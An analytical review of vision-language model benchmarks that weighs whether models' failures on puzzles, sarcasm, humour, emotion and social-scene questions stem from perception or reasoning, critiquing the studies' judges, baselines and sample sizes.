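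*NL-Eye* (2024) tests whether models can judge which of several pictured situations is more plausible given another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 79% right when it worked from reference descriptions instead of images. GPT-4o, working from descriptions written by other models, got 32% or 33%, depending on which model wrote them, which was in line with the results on the images themselves. The paper concludes that models can reason in text but fail at interpreting what they see. The drop is so large that this is probably at least partly right, but the two conditions differed both in which model answered and in what kind of writer produced the descriptions. Someone who knows what a picture is meant to show will probably mention the wet umbrella by the door, while a model told only to describe the room may notice the umbrella and leave it out.

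Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, avoided the problem of mixing models by using the same model to caption images and answer questions about them. A program generated simple images of everyday objects from eight categories, such as chairs and boats, each placed in one of four corners. Because the program had placed the objects, it could also write perfectly accurate captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote its own captions in separate conversations, then answered questions from the images alone, from its captions alone, from both together, and from the program's captions.

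| Task | Images | Own captions | Own captions and images | True captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify or compare objects | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Identify or compare positions | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| Pick out an object by its position | 57.5% | 75.6% | 55.8% | 66.0% |

The most important result is in the second row. When the model had to say which corner an object was in, it got 33% right from the image, against 25% for guessing. Yet it could write captions that gave the corner correctly most of the time, and it could answer from them. It had the information and could reason about it but didn't combine the two, much like the model that called a red traffic light green. Weng and colleagues therefore concluded that the bottleneck was in integrating visual information into reasoning. They also judged the model's own captions to be about as useful as the true ones,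 which holds for objects but not for positions. On position questions, the model got 27% wrong with its own captions and almost none with the true ones. So Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have had trouble both seeing positions and using what it saw.

In the third row, the model did better with its own captions than with the true ones, even though a perfect caption contains at least as much correct information about the scene as an imperfect one. The difference must have come from the wording or how the model read it. The program's captions had a stilted style, such as "A chairs located at the top left". On questions that required comparing objects, the true captions even lowered accuracy from 62% to 57%, where guessing would score 50%. So a model's score on descriptions also depends on how well it handles that kind of text.

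Captions helped larger models with positions as well. GPT-4o's accuracy on the position task rose from 89.0% to 97.3% with its own captions. But on a set of multi-step questions about object categories, its accuracy fell from 96.7% when answering from the images to 89.3% with its own captions, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 88.0% to 76.7%. Captions mostly add a chance of error when a model already handles the images well.

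The captioning instruction also helped. It told the model to state the category and corner of every object, the only two facts the questions covered. There is no such list of facts for a question like "Why is she crying?" A caption writer would have to guess whether the letter, the clock or the other people in the room matter, and guessing well already requires some understanding of the scene.

### Describing first, then solving

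A new version of the VRIQ paper, released in October 2026, uses a different diagnostic method on a subset of 209 puzzles: 98 grids, 60 sequences and 51 odd-one-out problems. The subset leaves out rotation and 3D puzzles, perhaps because they are hard to describe in words, so it doesn't cover two of the skills that need the most exact seeing. The sample grid puzzles printed in the paper are analogies between everyday things. In one, a cow is paired with a bottle of milk, and the model has to choose what goes with a beehive.

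GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description of every puzzle, and an annotator then checked each draft against the image and revised it where necessary. The description had to cover all panels and answer options without naming the rule behind the puzzle or favouring any option, so that it would convey what the image shows and leave the reasoning to the reader.

The tested model writes its description, reasoning and answer in one reply, and is told not to infer the rule or the answer while describing. GPT-5.2 then receives the image, the reference description and the model's description, and judges whether the model correctly identified the objects, the layout and the options, allowing small omissions. It is told to check only whether the description is accurate, not whether it would be enough to solve the puzzle, and its instructions don't include the model's answer.

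The VRIQ researchers checked their judge more thoroughly than Zhang and colleagues checked the similarity score in their sarcasm study. People labelled all 1,045 descriptions from the five models tested, and the judge agreed with them on 92.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. Because the judge, GPT-5.2, had also drafted the reference descriptions, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 label everything again without access to the first labels. The two models agreed on 97.4%. This is higher than GPT-5.2's agreement with people, so the models may share tendencies in how they label that people don't have.

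Because each description is labelled correct or failed, the formula that gave the missing accuracies for the sarcasm study also applies here. It weights the accuracy after correct and after failed descriptions by how often each occurs. The result is more reliable this time because all the numbers come from the same replies. The VRIQ researchers report the accuracy after a correct description, and the accuracy after a failed one can be found by subtraction from the counts in their appendix. Claude Opus 5 answered 190 of 209 puzzles correctly, including 163 of the 179 it had described correctly. That leaves 27 right answers among the 30 puzzles with failed descriptions. The formula gives 0.856 × 0.911 + 0.144 × 0.900 = 0.909, which equals 190 out of 209.

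| Model | All answers | After a correct description | After a failed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 56/209 (27%) | 13/25 (52%) | 43/184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 108/209 (52%) | 90/130 (69%) | 18/79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 177/209 (85%) | 175/193 (91%) | 2/16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 190/209 (91%) | 163/179 (91%) | 27/30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 184/209 (88%) | 156/177 (88%) | 28/32 (88%) |

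The method works as intended for the three older models, which mostly can't solve a puzzle when they can't say what is in it. After a failed description, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 23% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 2 out of 16 right, which is also compatible with guessing. If Qwen had answered the puzzles with failed descriptions as accurately as the rest of the puzzles, its overall accuracy would have risen by about 18 points. The same change would have raised GPT-4o's by about 6. These are probably overestimates, since the puzzles that a model describes badly are likely to be harder in other ways too.

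The results also contradict the diagnosis from February. GPT-4o gave 32 wrong answers, 18 of them (56%) after a correct description, and Qwen gave 101, 40 of them (40%) after a correct description. The errors that followed a correct description would count as failures of reasoning. With the separate perception questions, reasoning alone had accounted for under 4% of GPT-4o's errors and none of Qwen's. The earlier puzzles were different, abstract and much harder for these models, so perception may have played a larger part there. But the two methods also set different standards, because a description can pass despite small omissions, whereas a set of questions about counts and positions can expose any of them.

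Some wrong answers involve mistakes in both reasoning and seeing. The VRIQ paper gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image as it works. The puzzle shows stacks of logs and asks which stack comes next. The model counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs in the stacks. It made a reasoning mistake when it took this for the Fibonacci sequence, which runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and concluded that the next stack should have eight logs. It then made a mistake in seeing when it miscounted the logs in the answer options, where some logs hide others. Correcting either mistake alone might not have produced the right answer.

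### Right answers after wrong descriptions

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered about equally well whether their descriptions were labelled correct or failed. Claude got 91% right after a correct description and 90% after a failed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures differ by less than a point. Claude described 12 grid puzzles wrongly and still answered all 12 correctly, which would happen about once in 17 million attempts by guessing among four options.

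The percentages are based on small counts, and the judge makes mistakes. The judge failed 16 of GPT-4o's descriptions and also disagreed with the human annotators about 16, so the figure of 13% is uncertain. But 14 of the 16 failed descriptions went with wrong answers, though GPT-4o was wrong on only 15% of all the puzzles. A judge without access to the answers is unlikely to produce that pattern by accident. The judge and the annotators disagreed about 13 of Claude's descriptions. In the worst case, all 13 were bad descriptions that the judge had passed, and all went with wrong answers. Claude would then have got 27 of 43 right after a failed description, or 63%, which is still far above guessing.

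One possible explanation is that the judge fails a description for errors that don't matter to the puzzle, such as a misidentified object in one of the wrong options. This probably explains some cases, although the same standard picked out GPT-4o's wrong answers quite well. Another is that strong models can work out an answer from the options and the parts of the image they have read correctly. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) also reports correct answers from models that had misread crucial parts of an image.

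A third explanation is that the model doesn't work from its written description. Both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they write their visible reply. Such a model may already have solved the puzzle by the time it describes it, and may write the description only because the instructions require one. An incomplete or careless description would then not affect the answer. This would also explain why Claude described fewer puzzles correctly than GPT-4o did (179 against 193) but solved more of them. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, so it probably did use its description to reach the answer, and a mistake in the description would have carried over.

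The data don't show which explanation is right. Researchers can look for the visual information inside the model, instead of in its description, by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. A simpler check would be to alter the model's description and see whether the answer changes with it.

VRIQ reports that the two strongest models still get about 9–12% of the puzzles wrong when their descriptions are correct. The same models get 10–13% wrong when their descriptions have failed. The 9–12% is therefore simply their overall error rate, and for these two models it is little evidence that the errors came from reasoning rather than perception.

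### Adding a verified description

VRIQ also reports an experiment that gave three models the reference description along with the image and the question, with instructions to treat the description as reliable and use it together with the image. Accuracy improved, but the models still made errors. In the LLaVA examples, the model first described the puzzle wrongly and answered wrongly, then chose the right option when given the reference description. Only 25 of the model's 209 descriptions had been correct, so its errors in these examples seem to come from poor perception.

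The gain may also arise because the description lets the model answer without the image. In words, the puzzle with the cow and the beehive becomes a verbal analogy, and its answer options are jars of mustard and honey, a bowl of sugar and a bottle of maple syrup. A language model could choose the honey without seeing any of them, because texts that connect bees with honey are common in its training data. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on positions with captions alone than with captions and images together. Measuring how much the image contributes would require comparing scores with and without it, using the description in both runs.

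Descriptions are also hard to keep neutral. In another of the printed samples, an ice cube leads to a glass of water, and the model has to decide what comes after "a solid chocolate bar". The right option is melted chocolate in a bowl. Few people would call a chocolate bar solid unless they were already thinking of melting, so the word reveals part of the rule, even though an annotator had checked the description for this problem. Even "ice cube" picks out the feature that the puzzle depends on and leaves out colour, size and position.

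The errors that remain are therefore easier to interpret than the gains. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the objects and layout correctly but applied a wrong rule, and it got the puzzle wrong again after receiving the reference description. In another, a model recognised every object in an odd-one-out puzzle but sorted them by a rule that didn't single out any one of them. Missing visual information can't easily explain such failures, since the model had already described the puzzle correctly before it received a correct description.

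## How well do models read emotion, sarcasm and humour?

Researchers can't check what the author of a sad post feels, or whether a caption is funny, in the way they can check that honey goes with a beehive, so they have to decide whose judgement to treat as correct. Some rely on the person who posted the picture, and others on editors, experts or a crowd.

### Posts with their authors' own tags

*Seeing is Not Understanding* (Li and colleagues, September 2025) introduced EmoBench-Reddit, a dataset of 350 Reddit posts that the posters themselves had tagged as sad, happy, humorous or sarcastic. Each post has seven questions. Four test perception: the colour of something prominent, whether an object is present, where it is, and a free description of the image. Of the three that test cognition, one asks for a simple inference, such as the likely weather in a beach scene, one asks what emotion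 the poster wants to convey, and one requires "deep reasoning", which combines image, text and background knowledge.

The table gives averages over the nine models in the study, calculated from the published scores.

| Posts | Colour | Simple inference | Author's intent | Deep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 88% | 77% | 65% | 59% |
| Happy | 89% | 90% | 80% | 59% |
| Humorous | 91% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
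| Sarcastic | 74% | 82% | 69% | 48% |

GPT-5 correctly answered 97% of the colour questions about sad posts, but only 64% of the deep-reasoning ones. On sarcastic posts, GPT-5 had the highest deep-reasoning score of any model, at 63%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got only 27%.

In other cases, models scored higher on the questions that were supposed to be harder. GPT-4o identified the author's intent in 88% of sarcastic posts but got only 77% of the colours right. On humorous posts, GPT-5 scored 81% on deep reasoning and 66% on saying where an object was, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% on deep reasoning but 63% on the supposedly easier question about intent. The difficulty probably depends a good deal on how the individual questions were written, and not only on how much understanding they require.

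Li and colleagues suggest that sadness is hard for models because it requires empathy, while happiness has plainer cues. Their deep-reasoning scores don't support this, since the average is 59% for both sad and happy posts, and GPT-5 did worse on the happy ones (54%).

The intent scores may also partly reflect which answers a model favours. Qwen-VL-7B recognised 90% of happy posts and 31% of sarcastic ones, while GPT-4V recognised 61% and 89%. A model that answers "happy" whenever it is unsure will do well on happy posts even if it reads them no better than other models, and a model that answers "sarcastic" too often will do well on sarcastic ones. Li and colleagues report how often each model was right about each kind of post, but not what it answered when it was wrong, so readers can't tell skill from a habit of this kind. They also don't give the number of answer options or a human baseline.

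### The same posts twice

The 350 posts in *Visual Room 2.0*, which Li and colleagues released two months later, are almost certainly the same ones, though the paper doesn't mention this dataset. An appendix repeats three results from the earlier paper to two decimal places: GPT-5's 0.97 on colour for sad posts, GLM-4V-Plus's 0.95 on colour for humorous ones, and the small models' 0.31 on sarcasm.

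The category sizes also suggest that EmoBench-Reddit and *Visual Room 2.0* use the same posts. Li and colleagues described the posts in EmoBench-Reddit as evenly divided, which would mean 87 or 88 of each kind. *Visual Room 2.0* has 60 sad, 83 humorous, 99 happy and 108 sarcastic posts. EmoBench-Reddit gives nine models' scores on sad posts for colour, presence and description. After rounding, all 27 scores match a whole number of posts out of 60, but neither 87 nor 88 fits them all. The two studies are therefore best read as two sets of questions about one small collection of posts, so their agreement that models see better than they understand is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

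With only 60 sad posts, some of the scores also rest on small samples. A model had to get all four perception questions about a post right to pass the 75% threshold and reach its cognition questions. GPT-5's description passed on 72% of the sad posts, or 43, so at most 43 reached the deep-reasoning stage, and its 64% has a margin of error of at least 14 points either way. The fall from 97% is too large to be due to chance, but the three-point difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same question is too small to be meaningful. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, at most 26 sad posts can have passed.

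### Changing the joke

A score on unaltered posts doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on the detail that makes a post sarcastic. In the first Visual Room study, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out by editing three posts to change their meaning, then asking GPT-4V and Claude 4 about them again.

Zhang and colleagues took a photograph of a crashed laptop captioned "Best laptop ever!" and changed the caption to "Worst laptop ever!", which makes the post a plain complaint. GPT-4V and Claude 4 still called it sarcastic. The researchers also removed the irony from a picture about factory work by editing it so that everyone in the audience raised a hand to volunteer, and again neither model changed its answer. The third post was sincere. It showed a woman at dinner, with the caption "My husband still has pictures of me from our first date!" The researchers put an attractive woman in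 the foreground and moved the original woman to a small corner, which turned the caption into a joke at the original woman's own expense. GPT-4V took the new woman for the speaker and saw no sarcasm. Claude 4 called the post sarcastic but for the wrong reason. When the researchers wrote "Me" above the woman in the corner, both models explained the joke correctly.

The method is sound, but three examples can't give a failure rate. A model that handled 95 out of 100 such edits correctly would still produce five failures to show in a figure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few illustrative cases. The original posters' tags no longer apply to the edited posts, so the researchers assigned new labels themselves, and they report no check on whether other people agreed.

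The failures may also have different causes. With the laptop, the models probably did stick to the usual interpretation of a crashed screen with a short exclamation. With the dinner photograph, they understood the irony once they knew which woman was speaking. With the factory picture, it is unclear whether they noticed the raised hands.

A fuller test would use several hundred pairs of original and edited posts and have people judge both versions. It would give credit only when a model gets both right, so a model that called everything sarcastic would score zero.

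Zhang and colleagues' wider analysis of GPT-4V's mistakes doesn't isolate the cause either. They attribute 83% of its errors to misreading the context, 73% to misunderstanding emotions and 73% to missing common sense, which means many errors must fall into two or three of these categories.

### Cartoons and their captions

Research on humour had already compared models given a picture with models given a description of it. Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in suggestions, and the editors pick three finalists. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned the contest into three tasks: matching a cartoon with its caption, picking the better of two captions, and explaining the joke.

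In the matching task, a model chooses a cartoon's caption from five options. All five were finalists, but four belong to other cartoons, so the right one doesn't stand out by its quality. A language model that received only the captions scored 19.4%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The best model given the cartoons scored 62.3%. GPT-4, which Hessel and colleagues added in 2023, scored 84.5%, the best result for models given descriptions written by people. People looking at the cartoons scored 94%.

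The 22-point gap between the two models can't all be due to vision, because GPT-4 was also a much better language model. A fairer comparison uses the same language model, T5-11B, for both conditions. T5-11B scored 51.8% with descriptions generated by a vision model and 70.8% with descriptions written by people. The better descriptions raised its score by 19 points, but it still scored 23 points lower than people.

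Even the 19 points include some understanding, because the human descriptions covered what was unusual about each scene and came with links to relevant Wikipedia articles. One cartoon's winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To get it, a reader has to notice that the coffee mugs are enormous and would need a great deal of milk. A description that points out the odd size of the mugs already explains part of the joke, much as "a solid chocolate bar" gave away part of a puzzle in VRIQ.

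In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the matching task. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.3% from the cartoons, while DeepSeek-R1, a strong text-only model, scored 74.0% from human-written descriptions. Reading a description no longer gave a text-only model an advantage over a good enough multimodal model. But the cartoons and winning captions have been public for years, and Vural and colleagues suggest that o3 may have benefited from familiarity with the magazine's style.

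The human baselines in the two studies differ by more than the models do. In the later study, a professional caption writer scored 100%, but 21 people without that experience averaged 53%. Hessel and colleagues' 94% came from two of the researchers and a person who knew the project. On matching, o3 is therefore 11 points below Hessel and colleagues' human baseline but 30 points above the later study's inexperienced participants.

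Which caption counts as funnier depends on who chose the winner. Hessel and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 trained on the task predicted editors' choices better than the three people they tested (69.8% against 64.6%), while people predicted the crowd's choices better than any model. The professional in Vural and colleagues' study was right every time on pairs from Hessel and colleagues' benchmark, but agreed with crowd votes on only 60% of pairs that set a top-ten caption against one ranked about 1,000th, and on 40% of closer pairs, which is worse than chance. On these two tests of agreement with the crowd, o3 scored 69% and 55%. It was better than the professional at predicting votes, but it would be odd to conclude that it has a better sense of humour.

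Models sometimes miss a joke because they misread the drawing. Vural and colleagues trained models on worked examples of how caption writers reason, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's caption-matching score from 56.0% to 69.3%. One of their smaller models still mistook a Viking for the Grim Reaper, apparently because of the shape of his weapon, and chose a caption that fit the Grim Reaper.

### Comics, memes and metaphors

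Spotting that something is meant to be funny is easier than explaining why. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate abilities in their survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, and warn that a model can label a joke correctly from recurring surface patterns.

*Humor in Pixels* (2025), a benchmark of online comics, shows a large gap between detecting humour and understanding it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B all had F1 scores of 0.983 or 0.984 for detecting that humour was present, but GPT-4o scored 0.63 on one of the finer-grained tasks. Such similar high scores from quite different models are a little suspicious. Most of the comics are probably humorous, in which case a model could do about as well by always answering yes.

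Among the benchmarks with newer models, *MemeBench* offers the most detailed breakdown. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,253 Chinese and English memes, mostly from communities devoted to anime, comics and games, and asked 26 models to explain each one in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 26, and GPT-5.1 checked every explanation against a list of required points in four groups: what is visible, who the characters are, what background knowledge the meme assumes, and how the joke works. An explanation succeeds only if it covers every point.

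Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 60.3% of the memes, GPT-5.6 Sol on 40.9% and Claude Opus 5 on 38.3%. Every model covered the visible content more reliably than the background knowledge, by 22.6 points even for the best model. One meme shows an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette. A model described the image correctly but took it for a scene of political scheming. The official is Zhuge Liang, a statesman who mourns his rival Zhou Yu in a famous story, and the joke is that his grief deserves an acting award.

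This failure to understand the picture comes from not recognising a character and not recalling a story, and a person who had never heard of Zhuge Liang would fail in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 76.7% of the English memes and 49.9% of the Chinese ones, but the two sets came from different websites and covered different subjects. When Wang and colleagues let four models look up the likely characters and search the web, success rose by 3.6 to 7.4 points. The models' explanations then covered more of the background but less of what was visible.

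The totals are also low because the standard is strict. A meme has about 12 required points, and a model that covered each with 95% reliability, independently of the rest, would cover all of them for only 54% of memes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two judges and also converted the human explanations into checklists. Its own judging probably doesn't explain its lead, since the two judges' rankings of the models agreed almost perfectly. But both judges used the checklists it had drafted, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in the checklists.

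Memes have fairly settled meanings for people who know the references. When two people explained 150 memes without seeing the existing explanations, 98% of the existing explanations were at least partly compatible with theirs. Two human raters also agreed closely on whether a model's explanation succeeded, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84.

Researchers have built similar tests for image implication, meaning whatever a picture suggests beyond what it depicts. *MetaphorStar* (2026) traces these tests from DeepEval, which sorted implications into types, to II-Bench for English images and CII-Bench for Chinese ones. *M3R-Bench* (2026) requires a model to name what a visual metaphor is about and what that thing is likened to, and to justify the reading with evidence. Its human graders and Gemini gave closely matching scores to the explanations on 200 examples. That supports using Gemini as a judge,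 but it doesn't show whether two people would read the same picture in the same way.

### When people disagree about a feeling

The emotion in the photograph of someone crying over an acceptance letter could mean what the person felt, what a stranger would read in the face, what the poster wanted to convey, or what a viewer feels on seeing it. The person felt joy, but a stranger without the caption might reasonably answer sadness, and a viewer might feel amusement or envy. The Reddit tags show only what the poster wanted to convey. For their other questions, Li and colleagues had people revise ambiguous items until everyone agreed, which leaves one answer and no record of how many people first chose another.

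For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) preserved disagreement between annotators by asking 20 people per image which of eight emotions they felt, allowing more than one. The 10,344 images came from two older datasets, whose annotators had seen a single candidate emotion and judged whether it fitted. An image could therefore be labelled "anger" even if most people would have picked something else. The emotion with the most votes matched the old label on only 48% of the images. Chen and colleagues had deliberately included the images on which at least one of three models disputed the label, so this figure doesn't give an error rate for the old datasets. They also asked a fresh group to choose between the old and new labels on a sample of 120 images where the two differed. About 57% of the answers favoured the new label and 30% the old one.

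GPT-5 named the emotion with the most annotator votes 51% of the time, the best result among 11 models, and GPT-5.1 did so 48% of the time. On more than half of the images, no emotion got more than 10 of the 20 votes, so a typical annotator would often have missed the top answer too. Chen and colleagues also compared the whole spread of votes with the strengths a model predicted for all eight emotions. The correlation was 0.63 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, fairly close to the 0.70 between two random halves of the annotators. On several other measures the two models remained clearly behind people, particularly in predicting how strongly people would feel each emotion.

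Experts disagree as well. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had each rated for 40 emotions, from 0 to 7. For one face, their ratings of relief were 7, 0, 0 and 3. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.20 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most, where 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.47 on the five emotions they agreed about most, such as elation and anger.

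The benchmark's original evaluation concluded that multimodal models were on average no better than random guessing, but one of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three would have had to invent 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the experts on the five emotions was zero under this prompt, and 0.43 on the same faces under another prompt without the requirement.

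Hallmen and colleagues then tested 11 open models in two ways. When the models wrote out their ratings, their agreement with an individual expert averaged 0.43, a little below the agreement between two experts. When the researchers instead asked about one emotion at a time ("Does this face express anger?") and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes", the average rose to 0.55, and all 11 models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. The probability can reflect slight elation that a model leaves out of a written list.

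This doesn't make the models better than experts at reading faces, because averaging several opinions cancels out individual quirks and usually predicts another opinion better than any single person can. The average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.56, and only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, was clearly better than that. The improvement also depends on converting the probabilities to the experts' scale, which requires some expert ratings. Without that conversion, the advantage over written answers fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On real photographs of people posing six expressions, the new method raised accuracy by only 3 points, and it lowered accuracy slightly when neutral faces were excluded.

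All these ratings record what observers saw in a face. The generated portraits don't show real people, so there is no felt emotion to compare the ratings with.

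## How well do models infer intentions, social roles and causes?

Intentions and causes often leave visible traces, unlike the feelings of a generated face. A man who stops in the road and holds up his phone as a marching band approaches is probably taking a picture, and a chain that is pulling a load is taut. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about such traces. The companies Scale AI and Elorian released the benchmark in October 2026. It has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a silent video clip, and models answer in their own words.

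Tasks had to meet three criteria. The answer had to go beyond what the picture shows, so reviewers rejected a task if a sharp enlargement of the relevant area would make the answer obvious. The answer couldn't require calculation or expert knowledge, and every reviewer had to agree on it. Writers produced 3,466 tasks, of which 1,164 passed the first round of review, 559 the second and 522 the third. Because of the first criterion, all 522 should be cognition questions.

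| Domain | What the questions are about | Tasks | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | What happened before, how a mechanism works, what happens next | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space and objects | What is hidden, what fits or can be used, what is in reach, what someone else can see | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social understanding | Beliefs and intentions; roles, norms and power | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% |
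| Context | What would follow from a change, what pattern a scene contains | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the 25 models in the paper, with 53.6% overall, and most of the others scored below 40%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since overtaken it on Scale AI's Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about four points. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement on a checklist, though most checklists have a single item. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra got 6.6% of the questions right. It was told in that run to admit when it lacked information instead of guessing, so a model that guessed freely might have done somewhat better.

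The human baseline of 93.1% comes from 20 people, who together answered each task once under the same conditions as the models. Reviewers had already dropped every task they disagreed on, so people were almost certain to score high, and the baseline doesn't show how well people read scenes in general. But tasks weren't selected based on how well models did, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between people and models.

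### Are the chains pulling the plough?

One task about mechanisms shows horses harnessed to a blue plough. The question is whether the chains between them are bearing the plough's weight, judging by how they hang. The reference answer is yes, because the chains form straight, rigid lines, showing that the horses are pulling. GPT-6 Astra answered no, describing the chains as hanging in slack curves. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 also answered that the chains were slack, and all three models did so on all three attempts.

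GPT-6 Astra's inference was sound. Slack chains don't carry a load, so if the chains had drooped, the answer would have been correct. The model failed to tell a straight line from a curved one. The task also comes close to breaking the first rule, since an enlargement of the chains would show whether they droop, and only one short step would remain. The wording may have contributed too, because chains that are "hanging" sound slack. (Elorian chose this item as one of six that all three models always got wrong, so it isn't a typical task.)

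Another task about mechanisms uses a picture of a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. The question is what would have to happen to the object for it to move by itself. Someone would have to turn it over first, but GPT-6 Sol, a weaker OpenAI model, replied that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. That is true of robots in general but doesn't address this one's position. GPT-6 Sol may have failed to detect that the robot was upside down, or it may have detected this but not taken it into account.

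### Where the errors arose

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misidentifying a person or misjudging a size, and 41% to what they call latent inference, where a model misses or misreads something that the scene only implies. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about correct facts. Perception's share is large for tasks that were supposed to go beyond what the picture shows.

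The share depends on how the categories are defined. The largest single cause, missing the decisive cue (21%), counts as latent inference, but some of the cues are plainly visible, like the robot's wheels. Counting all missed cues as perception failures would raise perception's share to about 75%. Other causes could move from perception to inference. Assuming that two things that overlap in a flat picture are lined up in space (9%) counts as perception, but it is a mistake about depth, which a viewer has to infer. The failure closest to seeing without understanding, misreading an intention, a feeling or a relationship, made up only 4%.

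The next table shows the causes for five kinds of question, with GPT-6 Astra's score on each. A dash means less than 5%.

| Question about | GPT-6 Astra | Misidentified an object, person or role | Missed the decisive cue | Misread intent, feeling or relationship | Other large causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and intentions | 45% | 22% | 39% | 23% | Misread motion or order of events (12%) |
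| Roles, norms and power | 47% | 40% | 36% | 11% | Misread motion or order of events (5%) |
| How a mechanism works | 61% | 21% | 47% | – | Misread a hidden quantity, such as a force (13%) |
| What happened before | 56% | 23% | 18% | – | Misread which way something faces (21%), misread motion or order of events (20%) |
| What fits or can be used | 56% | 7% | 5% | – | Misjudged size or distance (62%), misread an overlap (22%) |

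Even on questions about beliefs and intentions, fewer than a quarter of the errors came from misreading intentions or feelings. On questions about what fits, most errors were about size. In one, a library shelf has room for two more white books if someone pushes the others together, but GPT-6 Astra said the space beside the last book was too small. The model may have misjudged the space, or it may not have considered moving the books, which would be a failure to infer how a shelf can be used.

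The labels are less certain than the percentages make them look. Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the image. GPT-6 Astra's answers average 40 tokens, about a sentence or two, and answers that short rarely show whether a model overlooked a detail or noticed it and thought it unimportant. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of those models received the same label. Guo and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are common to most models. But the labels may also agree because Claude Opus 5 received the same question and reference answer each time, and a reference answer that mentions a detail can lead it to choose the label "missed the decisive cue".

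An experiment that varied the number of video frames but kept the questions the same gives firmer evidence. GPT-6 Astra got 33.8% of the video tasks right with at most 10 frames from each clip and 51.7% with up to 500. The extra frames can't have improved its general grasp of intentions or mechanisms, so many of its failures with 10 frames must have come from not seeing enough of the clip. Three other models gained between 6 and 8.5 points, which could be due to chance. Only about six of GPT-6 Astra's 18 points came from raising the limit from 100 to 500 frames, and the model still got almost half of the tasks wrong.

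### Reading a social situation

Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25 models. On average they scored 24.4% on it and 34.1% on the other three. The format of the tasks would account for roughly three points of this ten-point difference, because about three quarters of the social tasks are videos, compared with 37% of the rest, and models scored 7.3 points lower on videos than on images. People also found the social tasks harder than those about time or space.

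Some failures result from missing a visible detail. In one such case, the question is why a man with a phone isn't crossing a road when nothing blocks his path. GPT-6 Sol said that he was accompanying the parade, not trying to cross. A model that detected the phone and saw that he was facing the drummers would need little insight into other minds to answer correctly. In another clip, a man at a theatre approaches a couple. GPT-6 Astra first explained that the woman was peering at him through opera glasses, but after enlarging individual frames it correctly answered that she had dropped her handkerchief.

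Roles can depend on equally small details. In one of Elorian's published items, models must decide whether people standing around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew. The open access panels show that they are crew, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 called them visitors on every attempt. The models may have missed the panels or failed to work out why they were open. Asked to pick the next customer at an ice-cream stand, GPT-6 Astra chose a woman who was already being served. The ice-cream stand error is more clearly a misreading of who was at the counter, because GPT-6 Astra correctly reasoned that the next person in line is served next.

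Other failures are debatable. Asked who in a meeting was paying the least attention, GPT-6 Astra chose a man on the grounds that he was looking at the camera instead of the speaker. The reference answer is a woman who is looking down. If the man was looking at the camera, the inference was reasonable, and people who look down in meetings are sometimes taking notes. Guo and colleagues treat scores on beliefs and intentions as agreement with their annotators, not as the truth about the people in the pictures. The same caution applies to recognising sarcasm, which also requires judging what someone intends.

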